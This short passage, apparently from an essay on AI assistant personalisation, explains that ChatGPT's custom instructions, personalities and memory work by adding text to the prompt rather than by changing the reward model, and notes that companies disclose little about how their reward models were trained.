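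Developers have made the most progress in letting users adjust an assistant. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions, choose a personality and let the assistant remember facts about them. These settings work mainly by adding text to the prompt, so they change the policy's input but not the reward model used to train it. Companies rarely describe their reward models in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether any commercial assistant learned from a range of scores or from separate rewards for different groups.
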